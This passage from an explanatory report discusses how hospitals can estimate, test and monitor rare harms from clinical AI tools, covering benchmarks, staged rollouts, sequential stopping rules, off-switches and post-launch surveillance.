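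The researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action on a nine-point scale, from harmful to carry out at the bottom to harmful to leave out at the top. An error counts as severe only if all three gave the action the most extreme score. A language model then compares each system's advice with the ratings, and its judgments match those of physicians about as well as physicians' judgments match each other.

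The main group of systems gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Clinical tools that search medical sources before answering did better than general-purpose language models. All the models did worse on the variants, which suggests that irrelevant details can lower the quality of their advice.

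The 2.9% rate for the best of these systems measures the potential for severe harm if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. It is only the first factor in the multiplication model, so a clinic using that system should not expect to severely harm 2.9% of its patients. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automated grader is strict and often counts an action as missing when the advice only implies it. The cases are puzzling ones that a doctor thought worth sending to a specialist, and straightforward visits may go better. Doing nothing would have carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher rate than for any system tested.

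The true rate in a clinic could also be higher. The researchers added missing details to make the cases clear, so a model may do worse when it has to find the relevant facts in a messy record. Reviewers can also introduce harm. In a randomised study with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that AI assistance improved the physicians' plans, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the AI had given them. The multiplication model excludes this harm because it covers only the tool's own errors.

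The choice of questions can greatly affect how many harmful answers a test finds. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five language models grade one model's answers for several kinds of harm. The graders flagged 13.4% of its answers to one set of medical exam questions as critical, but only 2.9% of its answers to a set of biomedical research questions. The graders also disagreed with each other, and one grader's misinformation scores were only 0.4 times the panel's average. The model being tested was also one of the five graders, although using the median score limits how much its own grades could improve its result.

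A hospital could in principle reweight benchmark results to match its own mix of patients, as with a targeted sample, but NOHARM is too small for that. It has ten base cases per specialty, so a system that made no severe errors on the cardiology cases could still have a severe error rate of 26% in cardiology. The variants of these cases add little information because they repeat the same ten problems.

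### Hippocratic AI's test calls

Hippocratic AI, an American company whose voice agents phone patients, has run a far larger simulation with nurses and physicians as testers. In the tests for *Polaris* (2024), an early company paper about the system, nurses played the patients and the researchers graded errors by possible harm. In the later programme, the clinician on the call flagged anything that seemed unsafe, the company's own nurses reviewed these concerns, and physicians settled the difficult ones.

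*Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), the company's account of the results, reports that advice with a risk of severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00% over four versions of the system and 306,965 calls. It calls this "complete elimination of severe harm risk".

No finite number of calls can establish that. Mukherjee and colleagues don't say how many calls tested the final version, but their confidence interval allows an estimate. They report that 99.58% of its advice was correct, with a 95% interval of 99.53% to 99.63%. For a proportion p and an interval of p ± d, the sample size is about

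n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.9958 and d = 0.0005, this gives about 64,000 calls, though the published figures are rounded and the true number could be from about 53,000 to 79,000. By the rule of three, zero cases of severe-harm advice in 64,000 calls gives an upper bound on the rate of about 1 in 21,000. The company says it has deployed the system in more than 10 million real patient calls, and at that upper bound, as many as 470 of them could have included such advice. The 0.00% could also be rounded, since three cases in 64,000 would appear as 0.00%.

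This is still a strong result by the standards of clinical AI. At the original rate of 0.33%, the same number of calls would have produced about 210 cases of severe-harm advice, so chance can't explain the drop.

The bound depends on the testers, however. If the clinicians on the calls noticed only half of the dangerous advice, it would double to about 1 in 10,000. Clinicians playing patients probably describe symptoms more clearly than sick people do. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that real calls involve background noise, indirect answers and switches between languages, and that many apparent reasoning errors begin with a misheard word. The developers may also have tuned the system to the testers' scenarios, as can happen with stored cases.

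The company's figures are also inconsistent. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) describes what seems to be the same programme, with 307,038 calls, but reports that the severe-harm rate rose from 0.06% to 0.10% and then fell to 0.00% over three successive versions. Mukherjee and colleagues also include a table in which human clinicians gave correct advice only 81% of the time but had a severe-harm rate of 0.00%, the same as the latest AI.

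Hippocratic AI's *A Multi-step Process to Ensure Safety* now reports a total of 725,000 test calls and states that real-world performance matched the simulations. This is the right comparison, but a match in overall accuracy, where errors are relatively common, would not show that the rate of severe harm also matched.

### Forecasting answers too rare to appear in a test

With a language model, unlike a drug or a human clinician, a developer can often calculate the probability of a particular bad answer to a given question, even if that probability is one in a million and the answer never appears in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic use these probabilities to predict what will happen when a model is asked many more questions than they tested.

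Let q(n) be the highest probability of the bad answer among n questions. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that ln(−ln q(n)) falls roughly in a straight line as ln n rises, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln q(n) by roughly the same fraction. The researchers fit the line to the riskiest questions in a small sample and extend it to larger n.

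Suppose −ln q is 18 for the riskiest of 100 questions and 12 for the riskiest of 1,000. The forecast multiplies this value by two thirds for each further tenfold increase in questions, which gives 8 for the riskiest of 10,000 and about 5.3 for the riskiest of 100,000.

| Number of questions | −ln q | Chance of the bad answer on the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 1 in 66 million |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
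| 10,000 (forecast) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 5.3 | 1 in 200 |

According to this forecast, a tool that looked almost perfectly safe in testing would be used for a patient for whom it would give the dangerous answer once in every 200 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, extrapolating to as many as a thousand times more questions. For the riskiest question, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for so large an extrapolation, but an error of that size could mean mistaking a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for one of 1 in 10,000. A hospital would find the method more useful for comparing two versions of a tool than for deciding whether either is safe enough.

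The method also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of those the tool will face, and that the linear trend continues beyond the data. The developer has to specify the bad answer in advance and have access to the model's probabilities, which many vendors don't provide. The researchers did not test the method on clinical advice. Omissions, the most common severe errors in NOHARM, would be especially hard to specify because an answer that leaves something out can be worded in countless ways.

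### Comparing the estimates with real injuries

These methods mostly find failures that somebody thought to look for. Reviewers grade the errors they recognise, planners flag the drugs they already worry about, and simulated cases cover only the situations their writers imagine. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that researchers who tested the triage advice of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health chatbot, planned to study children's care, medication safety and languages other than English next. Those are sensible additions, but test writers would probably not think to include the change from JPEG to PNG that disabled the SickKids model.

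A hospital should therefore write down the harm rate it expects and compare it with the rate it observes. If the multiplication model predicts one injury in 10,000 uses, the hospital should expect about three in its first 30,000. Eight or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the hospital could conclude that the estimate was too low. Zero injuries would be weaker evidence that the estimate was too high, since that would happen about 5% of the time even if the estimate were right, and more often if staff failed to connect some injuries with the tool. When injuries do occur, the hospital can check whether its reviewers had ever recorded the same kind of error. If they had not, the calculation left that error out, and refining its three percentages won't correct the estimate.

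## Deciding when to widen, pause or stop a rollout

A hospital group that expected three injuries and saw eight has to decide whether to continue the rollout. Knowing how many of the eight would have happened without the tool would help. The group can estimate this by comparing these sites with ones that don't yet have the tool, but only if it planned the order of release carefully.

### The order of release as an experiment

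In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool, and sites switch to it one at a time or in small groups until all have it. Ideally, the investigators randomize the order. At any given time, the sites still waiting are the comparison group. The design suits hospital groups that can train only a few sites at once, because some sites have to wait anyway.

The main danger is a time trend. Suppose four equal-sized hospitals adopt a tool that has no effect, one per quarter, while a complication becomes less common everywhere for unrelated reasons.

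| Quarter | Hospitals with the tool | Hospitals waiting | Complication rate at every hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 3.0% |

Pooling all five quarters gives a complication rate of 4.5% without the tool and 3.5% with it, so a tool with no effect seems to prevent more than a fifth of complications. This is because most of the data without the tool come from the early quarters, when complications were more common. The same trend can hide harm, since a tool that added one percentage point to the complication rate would show 4.5% in both groups.

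In *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (2015), Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues distinguish horizontal comparisons, between each site's results before and after it adopts the tool, from vertical comparisons, between sites with and without the tool in the same period. A horizontal comparison is fair only if nothing else changed, while a vertical one is fair if chance decided which sites went first. Most analyses combine the two and estimate the time trend from the data. If managers choose the order, for example by sending the hospitals with the worst results first, the analysis generally can't separate the trend from the effect of that choice. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design*, cite a review in which 67% of published stepped-wedge trials had not adjusted for the time trend.

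Staff also get better at using a tool, so its effect in the first month may differ from its effect after a year. A stepped-wedge trial can measure this because the sites have different amounts of experience at the same time. In the trial planned in *Impact of a transition nurse program*, six sites start at two-month intervals, so by the end they have two to 12 months of practice. Investigators can also exclude each site's first weeks from the analysis. *Appropriate medication use in Dutch terminal care*, the protocol for a trial of prescribing software, includes transition periods.

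Spill-over is harder to deal with. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* describes a planned trial of an AI alert in six units of one American hospital, where nurses mostly stay in one unit but doctors move between several during the day. A doctor who has learned from the alerts which patients to worry about may apply the lesson in a unit that doesn't have them yet. Care in the two groups of units then becomes more similar, and the measured effect shrinks, whether benefit or harm. Releasing the tool to whole hospitals reduces spill-over but leaves fewer sites to randomise.

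### Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alert

Kaiser Permanente piloted an early-warning tool at two hospitals in northern California from November 2013, then introduced it at 19 more in stages between 2016 and 2019 (Escobar et al., 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*). Every hour, the software estimated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. When the risk reached 8%, a nurse working remotely reviewed the chart and called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital.

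The rollout order was only partly random. The three hospitals that expected the most deaths and other bad outcomes went first, in random order. Geography and the availability of the implementation teams determined the order of the other 16. The first three launches took ten months, while the last eight took four months.

To find comparison patients, the researchers later ran the model on records from hospitals that did not yet have it and selected patients who would have triggered an alert. In this group, patients died within 30 days of reaching the alert threshold in 20.4% of 28,462 hospitalisations, compared with 15.8% of 15,487 with the system running. The relative reduction was 23% before adjustment and 16% (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%) after adjustment for time trends and differences between patients.

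Mortality was lower after activation at all 19 hospitals, but a general downward trend in mortality would produce the same pattern. The later hospitals also contributed little data. The first three accounted for 48% of the hospitalisations with the system running, and the last eight accounted for 9%.

The result is encouraging, but it can't be credited to the algorithm alone, because active hospitals also had rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock with no regular patients of their own. Escobar and colleagues found no clear change in treatment that would explain the lower mortality and could not exclude a broader change in hospital culture. Intensive care admissions also fell by about 6% among patients who never triggered an alert, perhaps because the dedicated nurses helped them too or because something else was improving.

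### MASAI and the demands of a rare outcome

Deaths were common among Kaiser's highest-risk patients, which made a difference fairly easy to detect. The Swedish trial MASAI studied a much rarer outcome. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas. The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

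Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, so the investigators set an earlier safety check, which required screening to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, while reading workload fell by 44%. The tool passed easily, but the minimum was lenient, because AI-supported screening could have found about 40% fewer cancers than ordinary screening and still passed.

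The final result came in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates correspond to about 82 cases among 53,043 women and 93 among 52,872, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

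The investigators had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior if the data ruled out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. An upper limit of 1.18 only just meets that standard. With about the same number of cases in both groups, the upper limit would have been about 1.35 and the trial would have failed, even with nearly 106,000 women. If a tool made no difference to interval cancers, a trial would need about 270,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% rise.

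MASAI is still strong evidence for the tool. The full trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and screening correctly cleared the same proportion of healthy women in both groups. But none of its analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble), so some of the additional detections may not have helped anyone.

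### A test that can stop at any time

Most hospitals can't wait for a trial of that size before deciding whether to pause a rollout, so they need a rule they can apply as each result arrives. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test, which let inspectors stop testing a batch of munitions as soon as the evidence was clear.

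The hospital first chooses a harm rate it could accept and one it could not, say 1 and 3 per 1,000 uses. It might then allow a 5% chance of stopping a tool with the lower rate (a false alarm) and a 20% chance of accepting a tool with the higher rate (a miss).

After each use, the hospital updates a ratio that measures how much better the higher rate explains the results than the lower one does. The ratio starts at 1. A harm multiplies it by 0.003/0.001, or 3, and a clean use multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998. The hospital stops the rollout if the ratio reaches

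(1 − 0.20) / 0.05 = 16

and accepts the lower rate if the ratio falls to

0.20 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.21

The rollout continues at its current size while the ratio is between these limits. Three harms multiply the ratio by 27, and it takes 261 uses without harm to bring 27 down to the stopping limit of 16. Three harms within about 264 uses therefore stop the rollout.

| Harms so far | Stop if the latest harm comes within | Accept the lower rate after |
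|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 778 uses |
| 1 | – | 1,327 uses |
| 2 | – | 1,876 uses |
| 3 | 264 uses | 2,426 uses |
| 4 | 813 uses | 2,975 uses |

A conventional test with the same error risks would need about 3,000 uses before anyone could draw a conclusion. Wald's test needs a little over half as many on average.

Accepting the lower rate after 778 clean uses does not firmly rule out the 3 harms per 1,000 uses that the hospital was trying to exclude, because the rule of three still gives an upper bound of nearly 0.4%. The test can accept the lower rate anyway because the hospital agreed to a 20% risk of a miss. A tool that harms 3 patients per 1,000 uses has about a 10% chance of producing 778 clean uses. Reducing the risk of a miss to 5% would raise the requirement to 1,470 clean uses.

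The sequential test therefore works better as a rule for stopping a rollout than as a gate for widening it. A sensible gate would combine the test with a minimum amount of evidence, such as 3,000 reviewed uses of the current version with no serious harm. Utah's newer pilots instead use a gate based on how often physicians agree with the AI.

The test also counts only the harms that somebody detects. If reviewers notice half of them, a tool with a true rate of 3 per 1,000 appears to have a rate of 1.5 per 1,000, and the chance that they detect no harm in 778 uses rises to 31%. The hospital should multiply both chosen rates by the share of harms its reviewers detect, which will make the test take longer.

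### Looking too often

Without such a rule, a team that keeps checking its results will often mislead itself. An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once. If the team runs it at five evenly spaced points as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%, and with 20 checks it is about 25%. Wald's limits account for checking after every use.

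The opposite mistake, retrying until the tool passes, is more dangerous in a rollout because people want to expand. Suppose the gate requires 250 consecutive uses without a serious harm, and the team starts a new batch of 250 after each failure. A tool that seriously harms 3 patients per 1,000 uses has a 47% chance of passing the first batch and a 92% chance of passing at least one of the first four. The team might truthfully report 250 clean uses in the approval document and leave out the failed batches. It should therefore count every use of the current version, including those before a restart.

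### When one case is enough

A single harm raises Wald's ratio to 3 at most, far short of the threshold of 16, but it can still be an excellent reason to pause. Suppose note-writing software copies one patient's allergies into another's record, and the second patient receives a drug that nearly kills her. The software clearly caused the harm, and the same fault can recur under the same conditions. Engineers urgently need to find out how many other records are affected, and they can search the logs while the tool is off.

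One death from sepsis after the tool failed to raise an alert is much weaker evidence, because sepsis deaths are common even without the tool. The death deserves an investigation, but pausing after every such death would keep the tool off almost all the time.

Knowing what caused a fault helps in deciding when to resume a rollout. Failing to reproduce the fault is a poor reason to assume it has gone away, as the second Therac-25 overdose in Tyler showed.

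A pause can apply to only some patients. Fosset and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model whose risk estimates become unreliable in patients aged 70 and over. A rule set in advance turns off alerts for that group only, and those patients go back to standard care. The team finds that a change in hospital routine has altered the timing of the model's data. They recalibrate the model and run it silently for seven days before turning the alerts back on.

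This sequence is sensible, but seven days may be too short. If 300 patients in that age group arrive in a week and 5% develop sepsis, the team should expect about 15 cases, but chance could easily produce from 8 to 23. A model whose predictions were still a third too high or too low could therefore pass.

Fosset and colleagues also match the response to the problem. If the model's estimates drift slightly and patients do as well as before, the hospital keeps monitoring. If performance drops in a vulnerable group, the hospital tests the corrected model in a new trial, possibly a stepped-wedge one. After a major failure, or a change in the definition of the disease, it stops using the tool until a full trial shows that patients still benefit.

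### The cost of waiting

Holding back a rollout also harms patients, though nobody can identify which ones. Suppose a tool prevents one serious error in every 500 uses and causes at most one in every 1,000. A hospital group could hold it at 1,000 uses a month or expand to 20,000. With the 19,000 additional uses, the tool would prevent 38 more errors a month and cause at most 19 more. If the two kinds of error are equally serious, the group should expand.

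The answer changes if the errors the tool causes and the errors it prevents are not equally serious. If it mostly prevents missed blood tests and occasionally causes a fatal overdose, the 19 errors it causes do far more harm than the 38 it prevents would have done. With these figures, the group breaks even when a caused error is, on average, twice as harmful as a prevented one.

The decision also depends on the group's evidence that the tool causes at most one error per 1,000 uses. That rate is the upper bound after 3,000 uses without an error. With less evidence, the same calculation gives a very different result.

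| Clean uses so far | Upper bound on the rate of caused errors | Errors possibly caused by 19,000 more uses | Errors prevented by 19,000 more uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 228 | 38 |
| 778 | 0.39% | 73 | 38 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 19 | 38 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 4 | 38 |

The comparison is deliberately pessimistic because it compares worst-case harm with average benefit. After 3,000 clean uses, the formula from Quigley and colleagues, 2/(5n), would give two or three caused errors instead of 19. But the benefit may also be overstated, because pilots tend to attract enthusiastic users. A group that would expand even on the pessimistic figures can do so with some confidence. If the decision depends on which figure the group uses, another month of closely reviewed use is probably worth the delay.

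Kaiser's rollout gives an idea of how much harm waiting can do. Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). They put this at 520 deaths a year, although 3.0 per 1,000 of the 153,000 annual hospitalisations they cite would be about 460. If cases arrived at a steady rate, roughly 16,000 patients crossed the alert threshold at hospitals still waiting after the first launch. If the programme caused the whole improvement, the wait led to around 600 deaths.

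That is an argument for hiring more implementation teams, because the number of teams limited the pace. It is a weaker argument for skipping the stages, since nobody knew in 2016 that the programme would work at the other 19 hospitals, and a rushed launch might have saved fewer people. Waiting is also easier to justify when it produces evidence. A hospital that holds a tool at 1,000 uses a month without reviewing the outputs delays the rollout and learns very little.

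### Letting an algorithm choose the next step

Software companies face a milder version of the same problem whenever they update an app. Some use a fixed timetable. Apple's App Store, for example, offers developers a release spread over seven days. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, instead calculate the size of each stage from the results so far. The company sets a budget, which is the total damage it will tolerate during the release, and a small probability δ of exceeding it. It divides δ among the stages so that

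1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T) = δ

where Δₜ is the risk allowed at stage *t* and *T* is the number of stages. With ten equal stages and δ = 5%, each stage may carry a risk of about 0.5%.

At each stage, the algorithm compares users who have the update with users who don't. It estimates the effect of the update and the uncertainty around it, then finds the largest group that could receive the update while keeping the risk of overspending at or below Δₜ. It never gives the update to more than half the users at a stage, because an even split provides the most information. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the update.

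In simulations with a 5% limit, the algorithm exceeded its budget only about 1.2% of the time. It failed when the update became steadily more harmful with each stage, because it relies on the future resembling the past. Li, Mao and Bojinov also found that holding back part of the budget for later stages sped up the release when an update started badly and then improved. This approach would suit a clinical tool that does worst in its first weeks because staff are still learning to use it.

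*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes an earlier method that likewise stops at 50% and leaves the final expansion to a separate calculation. In a hospital, that last step needs particular care because including everyone removes the comparison group.

Neither method was designed for medicine, and the basic version of the newer one could be dangerous when harms are rare. It can estimate uncertainty from how much the outcomes vary. If no patient in either group has been harmed, the outcomes don't vary, so the algorithm would estimate almost no risk and expand the rollout at full speed. Li, Mao and Bojinov offer an extension for other kinds of outcome, but a hospital would need to check how it behaved after a few hundred uses without harm.

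A hospital can build a cruder rule from the rule of three. If it has *n* clean uses and will tolerate at most *b* expected harms in the next stage, even at the upper bound of 3/*n*, the next stage can include

*b* × *n* / 3

uses. With *b* = 3, each stage can be as large as all the previous ones combined, so the total doubles every time. Starting from 250 uses, the hospital would pass 20,000 after seven more stages. A tolerance of one harm would limit each stage to a third of the previous total, and reaching 20,000 would take 16 stages. The rule is slow at first, which is when the hospital knows least. It also makes someone write down how many patients the hospital is prepared to see harmed, a number that most rollout plans leave out.

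### Designing the off-switch first

A stopping rule only works if someone can carry it out. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that hospital technology leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design the off-switch before a tool launches. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) calls for oversight groups with real authority to say no. It also describes a tool's autonomy as something that can be adjusted by degrees, not just turned on or off. This suits staged rollouts, because often the best response to a problem is to restore human review and leave the software running.

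Building a switch to turn the tool off is easier than deciding how it will be used. The hospital has to decide who may use it overnight, and whether that person needs permission from anyone whose budget depends on the tool. It should be possible to turn the tool off for one ward, one drug or one age group, since people will hesitate to use a switch that shuts down everything. Staff also need to know what to do once the tool is off. If an alert system stops sending alerts, nurses may assume that their patients are fine unless the screen shows that the system is off.

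Turning off a tool doesn't undo what it has already done. A prescription system may have approved hundreds of renewals for drugs that patients are still taking, so the hospital needs a list of those renewals and someone to call the patients. It should rehearse the shutdown and follow-up during the pilot, when a mistake affects few people.

A successful rollout can also make an AI tool impractical to switch off. In MASAI, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. If a screening programme reduced its staff to match, going back to two readers for every mammogram would give the remaining radiologists nearly 80% more reading, and there would be too few of them to read every scan on time. A hospital that wants to be able to stop using the tool has to keep enough staff who can do the work without it, which reduces the savings that justified buying it.

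## After launch: catching what the pilot could not

An off-switch helps only if somebody finds out that the tool should be turned off. For the rarest failures, this usually happens after launch, because only general use gives them enough chances to occur. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has a 2.5% chance of appearing in a pilot of 250 uses, but a hospital group that uses the tool 100,000 times a year should expect ten such failures annually.

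Those ten failures won't be obvious. Suppose an AI-written discharge summary leaves out a warning about a patient's blood thinner, and a busy doctor signs it. Three weeks later the patient bleeds and goes to a different hospital. Post-launch surveillance means collecting and analysing evidence of failures after a tool has entered general use. To connect the bleed with the software, it would need five things.

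| Requirement | In this case |
|---|---|
| Logged outputs | The draft as the software wrote it, with the version number |
| Linked outcomes | A way to match the discharge to a bleed treated elsewhere |
| A route for reports | Somewhere for the second hospital, or the patient, to send a concern |
| Someone who reads them | A named person with time to open the log and authority to act |
| A count of uses | The number of summaries written for patients on blood thinners |

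It is easy to forget to count how often the tool is used. Three reports from 3,000 summaries suggest a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, while three from 300,000 suggest 1 in 100,000. Without the count, a hospital also can't tell whether a rise in reports means that the tool is failing more often or that more people are using it. *Making AI Safety Routine* (Bhagavathula and Williams, 2026) recommends that each hospital keep a registry linking every model version to its clinical purpose and its outcomes. This registry would cover much of what the table lists, but the hospital would still need someone to read the reports.

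### Pooling across hospitals

Even a well-organised hospital may have too few patients to detect a rare failure. Suppose 30 hospitals each use a tool 1,000 times, and it fails seriously once in 10,000 uses. The chance that a given hospital sees no serious failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. About 27 of the 30 will therefore see none, and their staff will reasonably think the tool is safe. Across all 30,000 uses, we would expect three serious failures, with a 95% chance of at least one.

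The few hospitals that do see a failure will struggle to interpret it. A hospital that sees one failure in 1,000 uses may estimate a rate ten times too high, or dismiss the failure as a freak event. A second, similar case would make people take it seriously, but a single hospital has only about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing two, compared with 80% for the 30 hospitals together. Three failures in 30,000 uses would put the rate between about 1 in 48,000 and 1 in 3,400, which is a wide range but far better than one hospital could work out alone.

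Pooled records should still show where each failure happened and which version caused it. If three failures occurred at random across 30 equally busy hospitals, the chance that all three occurred at the same one would be about 1 in 900, so a cluster like that suggests a local cause, such as a laboratory format the tool misreads. Pooling also works less well when hospitals under-report. If they report only half of their failures, the chance that the pool contains none rises from 5% to 22%.

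Bhagavathula and Williams propose national repositories for such reports. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, has published a cheaper scheme that concentrates on devices whose unpredictability could seriously harm patients. It combines pooled registries with periodic retests on existing test data. Because the test data stay the same, the retests would catch changes in the software but not in the patients.

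The vendor is often the only party that already hears from all 30 hospitals, so it could pool their reports right away. But it also has the most to lose from the findings, so hospitals would benefit from contracts that give them access to the pooled reports.

### A Brussels hospital after its pilot

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, set up several of these arrangements before launch. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the hospital's assistant, a language model built into the patient record to find information, summarise histories and draft notes. The hospital can trace each response to the model version that produced it. Users can rate a response, pick a reason such as an omission or an invented detail, and add a comment. The project team reviews reported incidents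 every month.

| | Pilot | Hospital-wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | May 8 to October 13, 2025 |
| Users | 28 senior physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of responses rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
| Negative ratings | 22 | 100 |

Conversations rose 31-fold, but ratings rose only fourfold. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and gave more feedback because they knew they were being observed. Rating also takes time on a busy ward, and a clinician who finds an answer good enough has little reason to rate it.

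User ratings can easily miss rare failures. Users sent 20,225 messages during the hospital-wide period. If one reply in 1,000 had contained a serious error, there would have been about 20 such replies. At the average rating rate, the chance that nobody rated any of them would be about five in six. Clinicians probably report a dangerous answer more readily than they rate an ordinary one, but they have to notice it first.

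Someone also has to read the comments, because a team that looks only at negative ratings can miss errors. In the pilot, one physician gave a response a thumbs-up but commented that it had got an eye operation wrong. The surgeon's letter described work on two muscles, and the assistant had mentioned only one.

Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a systematic sample of conversations, or having a second model flag unsafe responses. Sampling would work, but it would take a lot of reading. If reviewers read 3,000 of the roughly 20,000 replies and found no serious errors, they could put the rate below 1 in 1,000, assuming they caught every error. They would also need to see the replies and the patient's record. To protect patients' anonymity, the researchers used only each conversation's opening message and title to classify how people used the assistant, which wouldn't be enough for a safety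 review. They also deliberately collected no patient outcomes, so the study can't show whether the assistant harmed or helped anyone.

### How closely hospitals watch

Many hospitals seem to do less than Saint-Luc. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of US hospitals were using FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence from live monitoring, most of it from rich countries and from radiology. It also found monitoring more useful where the hospital had already decided who would correct a problem.

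Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that none of the 12 studies in a review of clinical AI described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors earlier. Yesil does not name the review, and his headline goes further than the finding, because a study can leave out arrangements that exist. Even if the 12 were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to 22% of deployments having such a mechanism. Still, it would be odd for so many research teams to build a serious oversight system and not mention it.

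The Epic Sepsis Model shows how poor performance can go unnoticed when nobody checks a model after launch. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2021) compared its predictions with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight patients with an alert had the condition.

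This failure was common. If the model performed as badly elsewhere, anyone who looked up 30 patients with confirmed sepsis would have found about 20 without an alert. But nurses see only the alerts that arrive, so they have no reason to think about missing ones. Bhagavathula and Williams add that Epic kept the model's design and validation data private, which limited what hospitals could assess before they switched it on.

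Epic objected that the Michigan analysis ignored the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do first. That may be fair, but it means the model's accuracy depended on local work that somebody should have been checking. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use.

Recalls give a rough count of the faults that are discovered. Lee and others' 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, followed by delayed or lost function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation.

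The association treats these figures as a reason to examine clinical validation more closely. The link is plausible because a trial on real patients might well have caught a measurement error, but the timing of the recalls doesn't prove it. Many of the 950 devices were new, and a device on sale for ten months can only have had an early recall. A recall also requires someone to find the fault, so a device with no recalls may be safe or may just be unmonitored.

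### Harm that looks like illness or human error

An AI system's error can be harder to recognize than an equipment failure, such as an infusion pump stopping. If an AI-drafted discharge summary omits a warning and a patient on blood thinners bleeds, staff may blame the drug, which can cause bleeding anyway, or the doctor who signed the summary. If the hospital kept only the signed version, its records show only the doctor's omission.

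Plausible errors are also hard to trace. Bhagavathula and Williams warn that clinicians struggle to spot plausible inventions in AI-written notes, and that these inventions can spread into billing, quality reports and legal records. An investigator may later find several documents that agree because the same mistake was copied into all of them.

Counting injuries often won't reveal a rare failure. Suppose a hospital group's software writes discharge summaries for 20,000 patients on blood thinners and leaves the bleeding warning out of 100 of them. Five patients bleed as a result. If 1% of patients on these drugs bleed within a month anyway, the group would expect 200 bleeds without the omissions and 205 with them. Chance alone typically moves a count of 200 up or down by about 14, so the group could not detect the five extra cases from the total.

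The 100 faulty summaries are much easier to find. A simple program could compare each patient's drug list with the summary and pick out the summaries with no warning. But somebody has to think of running that search, and the idea will probably come from a doctor or patient who reports one odd case. Individual reports are therefore most valuable for revealing a kind of failure nobody had considered, and searching the logs can then show how common it is.

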